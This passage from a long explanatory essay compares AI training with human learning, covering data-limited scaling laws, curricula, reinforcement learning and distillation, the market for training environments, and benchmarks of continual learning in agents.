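The match also depends on treating a bit from the eyes as equal to a bit of text. For the brain's language areas alone, he estimates a capacity of 10^14 bits. The ratio of data to capacity is 0.0006 if only words count as data, and 10 if every signal that reaches those areas counts. People who are blind from birth learn to talk normally, so it is hard to believe that visual bits make up for the shortage of words.

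Even if Cannell is right about capacity, his rule covers only how large a learner should be for its data, not how well it will perform. The brain may have a sensible number of synapses for everything it sees and hears, but that doesn't explain how people become so good at language from a billion tokens.

### How long a learner waits for feedback

A language model gets feedback on every token. Many things people do give feedback much more slowly, and Cotra's forecast allows for this with *horizon length*, the amount of experience that must pass before a learner gets one useful piece of feedback. Guessing the next word has a horizon of about a second. Writing a small program might have a horizon of an hour, and running a sales campaign a month. The calculation is:

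training computation = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

Take a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per second, as Cotra assumed, and suppose it needs 10^14 data points, about one for each parameter.

| Horizon | Training computation (FLOP) | Experience required | Data points in a 30-year upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10^30 | 3 million years | 10^9 |
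| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^33 | 11 billion years | 280,000 |
| 1 month | 2.6 × 10^36 | 8 trillion years | 380 |

Cotra used ranges of values, so her medians for these estimates, about 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP, differ somewhat from those in the table. She thought transformative work would probably have long horizons, because developers might have to train for the abilities that evolution selected for.

The last column makes this model hard to apply to people. Someone who learned one thing a month would never learn to run a sales campaign, but people can learn to run one after a few hundred months of life, most of them spent on other things.

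Cannell rejected horizon length altogether, partly because researchers on scaling laws didn't use it. A reader replied that this was only an appeal to authority, which seems fair. Cannell's better argument was that brains and advanced AI systems learn by constantly predicting what comes next, so they get useful feedback however long a task lasts.

AI training has mostly gone the way he expected. Models train on nearly all their data with a horizon of one token, and only then learn from the results of long attempts. Cotra's figure for a month therefore looks more like what a learner would need if it got only final results. The problem doesn't disappear, though, because a sales manager can't learn whether a particular campaign worked from any amount of practice at predicting sentences.

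### Training on little text with plenty of computation

In most of the experiments behind the Chinchilla law, text was plentiful and computation was scarce. The brain is closer to the opposite case, with scarce data and plentiful computation. AI developers are moving in that direction too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the supply of web text grows about 3 per cent a year, while pretraining computation has grown about fourfold a year.

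The obvious way to use extra computation is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier research which found that up to four passes were almost as good as fresh text, with returns diminishing quickly after that. Qin and colleagues found that larger models benefit less from repetition, so the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

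Too much repetition causes overfitting, in which the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of extra passes and U is the number of different tokens.

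They tested what this implies for a budget of 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as new, the best choice is 700 million parameters and ten passes. Under the most detailed version of their formula, it is 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When they trained both models, the larger one reached a loss of 2.88 and the smaller one 3.02. The larger model is slightly more like the brain, which has an enormous capacity and hears most sentences only once. But for a learner that makes a single pass, R is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law, so it can't explain how people learn so much from so little.

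Kim and colleagues got larger savings by changing how they trained models on only 200 million tokens. With standard methods, more passes over the text and more parameters both helped at first and then made the model worse, and the best loss was 3.75. They then raised the *weight decay*, which discourages memorising by shrinking all the parameters a little at each step, to about 30 times its usual strength. With this change, the loss kept falling as the model grew, up to 1.4 billion parameters, which is 140 times as many as the Chinchilla ratio gives for that much text.

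They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model seems to learn somewhat different patterns from the same text. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would have with 3.75 times as much text. They extrapolated to infinitely many models of infinite size and estimated the limit at 5.17 times. An ensemble takes more computation to run than a single model, but they trained one small model to imitate eight others of its size and kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

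In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took this further with 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, which is less than a 13-year-old has heard and read. They saved copies of a 1.8-billion-parameter model at many points in its training, taught each new copy partly from the one before it, and combined the predictions. After 960 passes in total, the combined system did as well as a reference model would with 12.9 times as much text. On three sets of test questions, the reference model would need 16 times as much on average. But a strong ensemble had already reached about 10 times on the first measure, so the new techniques account only for the rise from there to 12.9. The final system answered only 49 per cent of a set of easy school science questions correctly, where guessing would get about 25 per cent.

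Another approach is to have a model rewrite the text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) made training 1.48 times as data-efficient by producing 32 paraphrases of each document. Inserting explanations that link one part of a document to the next raised this to 1.80 times, and the gains added to those from ensembling. A child who thinks over what an adult has said may be doing something similar. However, the paraphrases and explanations came from a separate model already trained on much more text, which is more like giving the child a well-read tutor.

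These systems are closer to the brain's combination of large capacity and little data. The table counts every stored parameter, including those of every model in an ensemble.

| Learner | Parameters | Different tokens | Parameters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 7 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 0.05 |
| Kim and colleagues (2025), one model | 1.4 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^8 | 7 |
| Kim and colleagues (2025), five models | 7 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^8 | 35 |
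| Mandal and colleagues, 128 saved copies | 2.3 × 10^11 | 10^8 | 2,300 |
| Human brain | 10^14 | 10^9 | 100,000 |

The 128 copies came from only two training runs and have much in common, so they are far from being one network of 230 billion parameters. Computation per token is perhaps a better measure. Over 960 passes, Mandal and colleagues used about 10^13 FLOP on each distinct token. That is about 35 times what DeepSeek used, and about a hundredth of what a brain uses, by Carlsmith's central estimate.

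These methods save far too little data to close the gap with humans. Chinchilla used 1,400 times as many tokens as a person gets, and the best of these methods cut the data needed by a factor of 16 compared with a fairly weak baseline. Kim and colleagues also estimate that their methods leave the exponent for data almost unchanged, so they expect the saving to stay at about five times however much text there is. With a better exponent, the saving would grow with the amount of text.

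The largest model in these experiments had about 3 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the methods work at the size of a leading model. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that with ordinary training, a fixed body of text limits both how large a model is worth training and how many passes through the text are worth making. Strong weight decay and ensembling can raise that limit. But *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best results can take an impractically long series of training steps, which must run one after another no matter how many chips are used.

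## How far the training of AI models resembles schooling

Turing expected to teach his child machine much as people teach children, and the comparison is still popular. The University of Rochester introduced its interview with Kanan by saying that training AI is "not unlike raising a child". How well the comparison fits depends on the stage of training. Pretraining on shuffled web pages doesn't resemble a course of lessons, but developers have since added stages with selected reading, marked exercises and a kind of teacher.

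| Part of an education | Nearest counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|
| Lessons in a sensible order | Sorting the training text, or saving the best of it for late in training |
| Textbook explanations | Text that another model writes in the style of a textbook |
| Exercises and marks | Reinforcement learning on problems a computer can check |
| A teacher who adapts to the pupil | Choosing problems by how often the model solves them |
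| Copying or being coached by an expert | Training on a stronger model's answers, or on its grades for each token |

### Lessons in order

In machine learning, a curriculum is a deliberate ordering of training material, usually from easy to hard. Researchers have tried curricula for decades with mixed results. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues (2021), who ran thousands of ordering experiments and found only marginal benefits when the data was clean and training went on until the network stopped improving.

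Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable recent results in *Beyond Random Sampling*. They trained more than 200 models, mostly with half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, and sorted the text by measures such as readability and variety of vocabulary. Models trained on text sorted by variety of vocabulary reached a best score 1.8 per cent higher than with shuffled text, in 18 per cent fewer steps. The largest gain, 3.5 per cent, came from starting with sorted text and then switching to shuffled text. A longer run of this kind on 100 billion tokens gained 3.1 per cent.

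Some of this benefit came from which text the models saw first, not from its order. When the team shuffled the easier text from the early part of training, the model still beat the ordinary baseline, though by less than with sorted text. The team also tried six measures of difficulty with several schedules each, so the best combination probably did well partly by luck. But when they repeated six of the better combinations twice, the gains held up on average.

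In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of text. One of their curricula sorted text by the age at which people usually learn the words in it, much like a school syllabus. It gave no consistent advantage on BLiMP, a grammar test that uses pairs of sentences. Sorting by variety of verbs raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 points on average, but gave no improvement in the model with 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on another kind by about 14 points.

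The curricula also made training more stable in the smallest models, but this benefit had nearly disappeared at 410 million parameters, so a curriculum may not help much in a model thousands of times larger. These curricula were unusual, though, because they often began with computer code and specialised vocabulary, which the formulas gave low scores.

Order seems to matter little in later training too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, ran 761 fine-tuning experiments on competition mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Changing the order, arrangement or mix of skills moved scores by 1 to 2 points on average, about what they expected from chance. The largest difference between two orders was 6.2 points. Two repeats of that comparison gave 1.0 point and then 1.5 points in the other direction. Doubling the training data added a fairly reliable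 4.6 points.

They also proved that the more ways of ordering the training data a team tries, the larger the best one's apparent advantage will be, even if order makes no difference. This is a reason to be wary of any curriculum that its inventors picked from a long list and tested once.

### Why shuffled text works so well

A child who starts calculus before learning fractions will probably learn little, but training a neural network on hard material early does much less harm. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, each update to the parameters averaged the effects of about a million tokens from a mix of easy and hard pages. Early in training, the effects of simple patterns such as word order add up because these patterns appear on nearly every page, while the effects of rare and difficult patterns differ and mostly cancel out. The network therefore tends to learn easy things first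 even when the text isn't sorted by difficulty.

Consistent with this, Elgaar and Amiri found that their smallest models went through the same sequence of phases under every ordering. The ordering changed only how long each phase lasted.

Sorting training material can also do harm, because a network that moves on to new material may overwrite what it learned before, whereas shuffling keeps returning it to earlier material. When Chen and colleagues trained models on two skills, mixing the skills beat teaching them one after the other by 4.8 points, and about three quarters of the difference came from models forgetting the first skill.

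The researchers explain the general result with an imaginary "patient student" who rereads two textbooks until nothing changes, never finds them contradicting each other, and never has to forget one thing to remember another. This student ends up knowing the same things regardless of reading order. Children are very different, since they have limited time, get bored and forget. Large networks are more like the patient student, though not in every respect. When the researchers made two halves of a dataset use different but equally correct ways of writing answers, how the data was arranged strongly affected which way the model used, but hardly changed how many answers it got right.

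A more mundane obstacle is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment. Developers normally reduce it towards the end of training so that the network settles. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted text from lowest to highest quality to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their usual schedule ended with a learning rate 300 times smaller than the peak, so the best text, which came last, had the least effect. Sorted text clearly beat shuffled text when the learning rate was constant, but lost most of this advantage under the usual schedule. They recovered it by reducing the rate less and averaging several late copies of the model, which raised scores on standard tests by 1.64 per cent over ordinary training on shuffled text.

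This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues got better results than most, since they kept the learning rate fixed.

The same problem affects the middle stage of training, when developers add carefully chosen mathematics, science and code. In over 250 runs, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) varied when a model saw a fixed amount of mathematical text. Starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text worked better when the learning rate fell throughout this stage, while saving all the mathematics for the end worked better when the rate stayed constant. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics began and lowering it only in the last 10 to 40 per cent of the remaining time. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) similarly reports that extra curated text in the last tenth of training helped under one learning-rate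 schedule and slightly hurt under another.

Saving the best text for late in training looks like a sensible syllabus, but whether it works depends heavily on the size of the adjustments to the model. A teacher, by contrast, holds back calculus until the sixth form because pupils couldn't follow it earlier.

### Textbooks written for models

Web pages seldom explain things in a good order or give worked examples, but developers can have a model write text that does. In the best-known early attempt, *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 7 billion tokens. Most of these were computer code selected for its educational value, and up to a billion were Python textbooks written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Further training on a small set of exercises with solutions raised phi-1's score on a standard programming test from 29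 to 51 per cent, which was competitive with much larger models.

The exercises had the same format as the test, so some of the improvement in score was probably exam practice. The textbooks also depended on GPT-3.5, which had learned from an enormous amount of ordinary text. School textbooks similarly condense what other people took centuries to work out. But phi-1's small training set leaves out most of the data that its training relied on.

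### One graded exercise

Reinforcement learning is the part of AI training most like homework. Suppose a model is given the problem "Pencils come in boxes of 12, and a box costs $3. How much do 60 pencils cost?" The model writes four separate solutions. Three get $15 and score 1. The fourth multiplies 60 by 3, gets $180 and scores 0.

As in DeepSeek's method, training compares each score with the group's average, which here is 0.75. Every token in a correct solution becomes more probable, in proportion to its lead of 0.25, and every token in the wrong one becomes less probable, in proportion to its shortfall of 0.75. (Some versions rescale these numbers first.)

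This procedure doesn't identify the mistake. If the fourth solution began by correctly noting that a box holds 12 pencils, that sentence gets the same penalty as the bad multiplication. A solution that reaches $15 through two errors that cancel gets full credit. The method works because useful steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, so their effects build up over many problems, while the effects of irrelevant wording tend to cancel.

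If all four solutions are right, or all four are wrong, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* points out this weakness and notes that developers typically use eight or more attempts per problem. But even eight attempts will usually all fail on a problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time, since the chance of any success is only 8 per cent. If the model solves the problem half the time, eight attempts have an over 99 per cent chance of including both right and wrong answers.

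This gives the order of problems a much clearer role than it has in pretraining. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), a curriculum that adapted to the model's progress gave the best final accuracy, followed by a fixed order from easy to hard, then random order, then hard to easy. *AdaCuRL* (2025) reports that rating the difficulty of problems by the model's own performance worked better than using a stronger model's ratings. A good tutor also judges difficulty by watching what the pupil can do. Each paper tested its own curriculum, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but there is a good mathematical reason to expect one.

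### How much a score teaches

A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when both results are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per score is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 75 per cent this is 0.81 bits, and at 1 per cent it is 0.08.

A whole course of such exercises therefore contains little information. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 7,500 arithmetic word problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set. That makes 90,000 scores, which contain at most about 11 kilobytes of information. *sft v rl* (2025) quotes a similar estimate by John Schulman, of the AI company Thinking Machines, that 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each give at most about 320,000 bits.

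A teacher's written correction contains far more information. A hundred-word correction is about 133 tokens long. The scaling law gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which corresponds to 2.8 bits per token, so the correction contains about 370 bits. Many of those bits reflect the teacher's choice of words and not the mathematics, but just pointing to the faulty step in a 32-step solution conveys 5 bits, and explaining the error conveys more. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail score on a program as a filter and not a teacher, because it doesn't show where the program failed or why.

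Even a slightly more informative reply can greatly reduce the practice a learner needs. A learner guessing a number between 1 and 1,000 needs about 500 guesses on average if it hears only "right" or "wrong", but at most ten if it hears "too high" or "too low". Turing's pupil, who had to discover a poem by guessing, heard only whether each guess was right or wrong.

The difference is even larger in comparison with pretraining. *bits per sample* notes that a model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets one score. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, that score provides at most one bit of information, while pretraining on the same number of tokens would provide about 56,000 bits.

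So it is puzzling that reinforcement learning works as well as it does, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) observes. The experiment by Morris and colleagues suggests part of the answer. They froze all 7.6 billion parameters of a model and added an adjustment controlled by 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. Reinforcement learning on those numbers raised the model's score on word problems from 76 to 91 per cent, while training them on worked solutions raised it only to 83 per cent.

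The proposed explanation is that a score contains little information, but all of it is relevant. A worked solution contains much more, including the author's style and phrasing, and training doesn't separate the relevant parts from the rest. A network with only 13 adjustable numbers can't store all of it.

Twenty-six bytes cannot hold a course in arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do most of the arithmetic, and the training made it do so more reliably. The paper also says this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because a table elsewhere in the paper gives the same model a starting score of 88 per cent. In this case, practice was something like a few weeks of exam coaching for a pupil who has already taken the course. Longer practice could still teach new skills, and programs have learned board games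 from wins and losses alone.

### Learning from a teacher model

In *distillation*, a model called the student learns to imitate another called the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes solutions and the student learns to predict them token by token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but they come in positions a beginner will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning is like playing many games alone and hearing only who won. The essay recommends the equivalent of a coach who grades each of the student's own moves.

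To do this, the student writes a solution and the teacher model calculates how probable it finds each token. The penalty for a token is:

log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is 3.9. If both give it 0.5, there is no penalty. In one example, the student was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan and treated the question as an arithmetic problem. The largest penalties fell on the phrases that led to this mistake. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it followed from what came before. Examiners apply the same principle when they give marks for correct working after an early slip.

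Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of the Qwen models, who started with a model that scored 55 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent and took 17,920 hours of chip time. Grading by a teacher model instead raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours.

Those 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, and a good teacher has to exist first. DeepSeek solves this by using its own specialist models as teachers.

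It is also unclear how much the student learns from the teacher's knowledge. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* reports that the grades are noisy, that the method works mainly by discouraging tokens that are already improbable, and that doing this without a teacher also produces large improvements. Thinking Machines got slightly better results from a teacher the same size as the student than from one four times as large. A more capable teacher is evidently not always a better one, though the smaller teacher may still have been useful, since it had more training than the student.

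### The business of setting exercises

A model can practise mathematics with only questions and correct answers. To practise office work, it needs an *environment* (a simulated workplace where it can take actions) and a way to score the result. For example, the model might have to find an overcharge in a company's invoices and email the supplier. A program would then check the email and the accounts.

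Companies now sell environments and data for training AI models. The packages in iMerit's *Environments and Training Data for RL Gyms* include invented business data, working software tools, tasks written by experts, variations on each task and marking schemes. Producing these materials involves a fair amount of what a teacher does when preparing lessons. Dina (2026) reported in July, in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, that Bespoke Labs, another supplier, had raised $40 million from investors including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

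The total size of the business is hard to estimate, partly because AI developers also build environments themselves. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The company may not have spent that much, but the figure suggests that giving models practice had become a major cost.

### Whether this amounts to an education

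The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton made the best-known case for learning by doing in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that a system that learns only by imitating people will struggle to go beyond what people know, and that good human data is running out. A system that acts and sees the results can produce its own data, which improves as the system does. Their example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and then generated around 100 million more through practice. They also wanted the system's rewards to come from measurable effects in the world, not just from a person's opinion of a plan.

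If they are right, AI training will come to look more like growing up, though not necessarily more like school. A toddler learns about gravity by dropping things, without a teacher.

Other researchers share their dissatisfaction with text but propose a different remedy. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, describes companies that train "world models" on space, movement and physical objects. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start one of these companies, wants an AI agent to be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. Such training would give an AI some of the experience a child has before starting school, but the AI could still learn mostly by prediction.

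However, most of what a language model knows still comes from predicting text. At about 3 bits per token, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens contain about 10^14 bits. A hundred million graded attempts would contain at most 10^8 bits, a million times less. This ratio exaggerates the difference in importance, because the 13-parameter experiment shows that a small amount of information can matter a lot. But the exercises depend on what the model has already learned in pretraining.

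Schooling is a reasonable description of the later stages of training but a poor one of pretraining. Educated people also learn a great deal from reading, and the web contains plenty of lectures, textbooks and corrected homework, but nobody had to put these in order or decide when the model was ready for them. A language model learns to write fluent English before it has anything resembling a teacher, whereas Turing's pupil needed one from the start.

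Exercises also tend to cover one kind of task at a time. Kanan told the University of Rochester that infants learn to control their movements, then to walk, then to run, with each skill building on earlier ones, and that today's language models don't show this cumulative learning. He also complained that they rarely ask for clarification when unsure, as a teacher would want any pupil to do.

Some skills do carry over from one task to another. When Morris and colleagues trained the 13 numbers on one set of difficult mathematics problems, the average score on six tests rose from 40 to 50 per cent, but all six tests were in mathematics. Schools expect a skill like reading to carry over more widely, since pupils learn it in one class and use it in all the others. In a language model, the skills that are useful in every subject come mostly from pretraining.

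## Learning that continues after release

A newly qualified tax lawyer keeps learning for decades, and an emulation of that lawyer would too, because it would copy whatever in the brain makes lasting learning possible. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release. This is one of the clearest differences between the models of 2026 and a brain, and it limits the comparison with schooling, since people learn much of what makes them useful after they leave school.

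*Continual learning* means that a model retains what it learns from new experience after its main training, without losing old skills. The main obstacle is technical, but developers also have some reasons not to want it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on an AI news site, points out that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on everyone's feedback. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests might not be valid for a model that keeps changing.

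### How new training overwrites old skills

Suppose a small model predicts how many ice creams a café will sell in a day:

sales = a × weekend + b × sunny

"Weekend" is 1 on a weekend and 0 otherwise, and "sunny" works the same way. Both parameters, a and b, start at 0. The owner first trains the model on sunny weekends, when the café sells 200. Both inputs are 1, so training raises a and b equally, until each is 100. Then the owner trains it only on rainy weekends, when the café sells none. This lowers a to 0 and leaves b at 100. The model now gets rainy weekends right but predicts 100 sales for a sunny one instead of 200.

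The model could represent both facts, since a = 0 and b = 200 would fit all the data, and it would have learned those values if training had alternated between the two kinds of day. But nothing in the rainy data showed that b had to rise when a fell.

Large networks have the same problem because each parameter helps with many tasks. Researchers have known about this problem, called *catastrophic forgetting*, since 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). The damage isn't always catastrophic. When Chen and colleagues taught language models two skills in turn, forgetting lowered scores by about 3.6 points. But they taught only two skills, and a year in a job involves many small lessons.

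People forget too, but usually gradually. The brain seems to avoid worse forgetting by dividing the work of learning. As Transformer explains, the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the cortex changes slowly.

Updating a model's parameters can work well in a narrow job, where the model has far fewer skills to preserve than a general language model does. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict when machines at Bosch need maintenance. The data covered 25 product configurations over five years, and a model had to learn each new one without getting worse at those still in production. The machines produced too much data to keep it all for retraining. Methods designed to limit forgetting cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included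 ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

### Substitutes for lasting learning

The simplest substitute is to leave the parameters unchanged and put the experience in the prompt. In early 2026, several companies' models accepted prompts of 1 to 2 million tokens. An employee who hears and reads 21,000 words a day, the figure used earlier for a child, takes in about 28,000 tokens. Over six months that is 5 million tokens, not counting anything else the employee sees.

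Epoch AI reports that prompt lengths have been growing 30-fold a year, which would soon close this gap. But the longest prompts can't have grown that fast since late 2023. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 128,000 tokens then, and two years of 30-fold growth would have raised that to 115 million. Long prompts also need a lot of memory, because the chips have to store intermediate results for every token.

Commercial agents therefore rely heavily on notes. Claude Cowork and Codex, the work agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, have set routines for saving memories and "skills" (written procedures for a type of task), and the agent can choose what to save. Other systems keep a searchable store and paste passages that seem relevant into the prompt. Either way, the model can use only written information that the software retrieves. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's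 coding agent, often undid an improvement they had worked out together. It had replaced their long conversation with a summary that left out the reason for the change.

Companies can also retrain a model from time to time. Transformer describes this as training again on all the old data plus the new, but a reader objected that developers can start from the existing parameters and mix only some of the old data with the new. This works if the mixture covers the skills worth keeping, but it is less suited to learning from one person's working day. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that attempts to update a model during use usually end in catastrophic forgetting, or in very small updates because there is so little useful data.

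Low-rank adaptation, or *LoRA*, is a kind of retraining that uses less computing power. It freezes the model and trains a small addition to it. The parameters in one layer of a network form a grid, W. LoRA replaces W with W + B × A, where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly, but while it is in place it can still interfere with old skills. Transformer also reports that the method suits small updates better than large changes in skill.

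Some researchers want networks that update themselves while in use. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory network to a large frozen one, and the small network changes its own parameters when it receives surprising input. Google's later Nested Learning design, loosely inspired by brain waves, combines fast layers that change immediately with slow ones that preserve older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several tests.

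HOPE had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Google didn't test whether it could pick up new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that HOPE was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, whether the work might be enough for continual learning, he said he doubted it.

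Others are more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He has co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of another start-up, Engram, explain that they want to train a team's knowledge directly into a model's parameters. These are plans, and the strongest evidence that they could work at scale would be a large general model that learns this way.

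### Testing for learning on the job

Doing a job well isn't evidence that a model learned it on the job, because it may have known how beforehand. A test of learning needs something to discover that wasn't in the training data, and a comparison with the same system starting fresh. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), for instance, compares how agents do on harder tasks with and without first completing two related easier ones. The details should also change between attempts, so that repeating a remembered action isn't enough. *AhaBench* (2026) removes the record of the earlier experience to test whether the agent can still use the lesson.

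Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure the benefit of experience like this:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 when it starts fresh and 55 with experience has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent.

One of their six tasks is to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels that lists electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. An agent that works this out can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong. The researchers found that agents often failed to correct early mistakes even after feedback.

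The table gives the average gain for three models from early 2026 with different ways of keeping experience.

| What the system keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its full history, in the prompt | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Its own notes | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| A searchable memory (Mem0) | | 20.2% | |
| A running "playbook" of lessons (ACE) | | 8.6% | |

The 25.4 per cent was the best result for any system. Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the full history works better than using systems built to manage memory. That is true of most of these comparisons, but the margins of error run from about 3 to 9 points, Mem0 did as well as the full history, and Gemini did slightly better with notes. GPT-5.4 with its full history improved within one version of a task but kept almost none of the benefit when the version changed, so a system can evidently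 fail to retain what it learned even when none of its parameters have changed.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with college students on 20 text games that have hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one, players get promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard doesn't help. The scores cover five attempts per game, or ten for the hardest. In the table, Claude Code and OpenCode are the software that ran the model and let it keep files.

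| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student at each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| Five best students at each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |

The best people beat every agent, but the human score for each game is the best of 21 to 30 students' scores, while the agents' scores are averages of three runs. The strongest agents beat the average of the top five students, so they probably learned these games better than most students. People seemed more willing to try something new. After a worse attempt, the three best students set a personal record on the next one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for agents.

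The experiment also tested Claude Opus 5 without memory between attempts. It averaged 36.6, compared with 48.2 when the prompt contained full records of earlier attempts. Turning the records into lessons sometimes helped and sometimes hurt performance. In a game about making gems, one system wrote a rule after a single combination failed, and the rule excluded many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

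Some models learned what to do without learning the underlying rule. When the characters and layout changed between attempts but the rule stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per attempt fell from 4.9 points to 2.2, because it tested each new character from scratch. Opus 5's improvement fell only from 4.1 points to 3.5.

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, in which later assignments build on earlier ones. In one series, the agent works for a team whose chips use an old processor design. It finds out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, adapts and tests those fixes, and then writes a notice for customers about chips already sold. To get the next assignment, the agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. With one chance to revise failed work, Claude Opus 5, the best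 performer, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished 23 per cent of the series.

These figures don't show how much Opus 5 learned. It passed 86 per cent of first assignments and between 66 and 85 per cent of the later ones it reached, but the later ones have longer checklists, and it reached them only in series where it had already done well. According to the paper, measuring the value of what an agent remembers from earlier series would require a second run in which its memory is wiped before each series.

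Several systems therefore learn from experience in the modest sense that they do better with it than without it. No test has shown a system learning a job over six months as a person does, and none of these tests lasted nearly that long. The longest run in *Continual Learning Exam* took about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. All three larger studies also kept the models' parameters fixed, so they didn't test how well a leading model would do if it trained on its own work.

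### Whether AI needs to learn on the job

Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of this ability was the main reason large companies weren't using AI to transform their work. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy up interview transcripts and choose clips. He rated them five out of ten and still hired people, because "LLMs don't get better over time the way a human would." He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, sending each one away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

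The game results count against part of the analogy, because a model that starts afresh with a record of earlier attempts improves a good deal. But it is much harder to write down how to blow into a saxophone than to write down that stealing lunches leads to promotion. Patel's example of a video editor who gradually learns the boss's taste is somewhere in between in difficulty, and these tests don't cover it.

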